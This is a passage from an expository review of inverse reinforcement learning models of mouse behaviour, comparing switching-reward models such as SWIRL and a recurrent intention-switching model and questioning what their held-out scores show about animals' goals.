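*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), by Hao Zhu and colleagues, suggests that animals' goals change abruptly, so its model switches between several rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), by Ke, Wu and colleagues, adds two kinds of memory to this approach. In its model, SWIRL, the chance of switching depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on both its current and previous locations.

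Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's records into 238 paths of 500 steps, much longer than Ashwood and colleagues' paths, and fitted the model to 80% of them. They found three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the fitted reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense because the port wouldn't give more water for 90 seconds. The version with both kinds of memory predicted the held-out paths better than versions with only one kind or neither, and every version did better than a single fixed reward.

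Ke and colleagues kept three modes for simplicity, because a fourth mostly split exploration into two similar modes. Rewards that depended on three or four places fitted even better than those that depended on two. The held-out paths presumably came from the same ten mice as the rest, so the test shows that the model can predict more of those mice's behaviour, but not that it works for new mice.

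Ke and colleagues also tested the model on mice that wandered an empty arena without any reward from the experimenters. They used 159 sequences of nine common behaviours, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. Models that inferred rewards predicted held-out behaviour better than models that learned directly which behaviour follows which. This is some evidence for rewards over the kind of bare policy that Hayden and Niv favour. But a "reward for pausing" that a model infers from pauses explains little by itself. Dopamine recordings provided an independent check, and their correlations with the five inferred rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The higher correlations are encouraging, but it is unclear why some inferred rewards should match dopamine and others should not.

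*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents the most recent model in this line. It uses a small neural network to summarise the path so far and set the weight on each reward. On the same 238 paths, Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 with three rewards, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL (closer to zero is better).

| Number of rewards | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the mouse's actual move |
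|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

The percentages assume that the scores are natural logarithms per step. Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards because these matched drinking, going home and exploring, and because adding more rewards improved the scores less. The scores keep improving up to six rewards, so they don't show that mice have three goals.

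A bigger problem with these scores is that the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step, and its output determines which rewards the model uses to explain that move. If the reported scores use those outputs, they rely partly on information about the moves being predicted, and adding rewards gives the model more ways to use that information. SWIRL's score, by contrast, depends on predicting each move from earlier ones. The comparison between the two models may therefore be unfair, and the steady improvement with more rewards may have little to do with the mice's behaviour.

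#### One changing need or several rewards

Even a perfect score for a switching model wouldn't show that an animal lacks a single value function. The animal on the path between food and water might have one reward when thirsty and another when hungry, or a single reward that depends on both place and need. Both descriptions assign the same rewards, so they predict the same path. The fair comparison for a switching model is a single function whose inputs include a measure of need, such as the time since the last drink. None of these three studies tested such a function on the mice.

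The two accounts predict different behaviour if an animal can foresee its own needs. All three models calculate the best action as if the current reward will never change. An animal that maximises one function of place and need would also plan for the need it will have next. For example, a hungry mouse might have a choice of two feeders and want water as soon as it has eaten. It gets a reward of 1 for the food and 1 for the water, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

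| Feeder | Steps to food | Further steps to water | Return from food alone | Return from food and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Far | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.54 |

A mouse that considers only its hunger goes to the near feeder, while one that plans for its coming thirst goes to the far one. Some animals seem to prepare for future needs, as the rats did when they warmed themselves before an expected dose of alcohol, though that response may not involve planning a route. The experimenter would also have to measure how steeply the mouse discounts delayed rewards, because with γ below about 0.65 even a mouse that maximised a single function would choose the near feeder.
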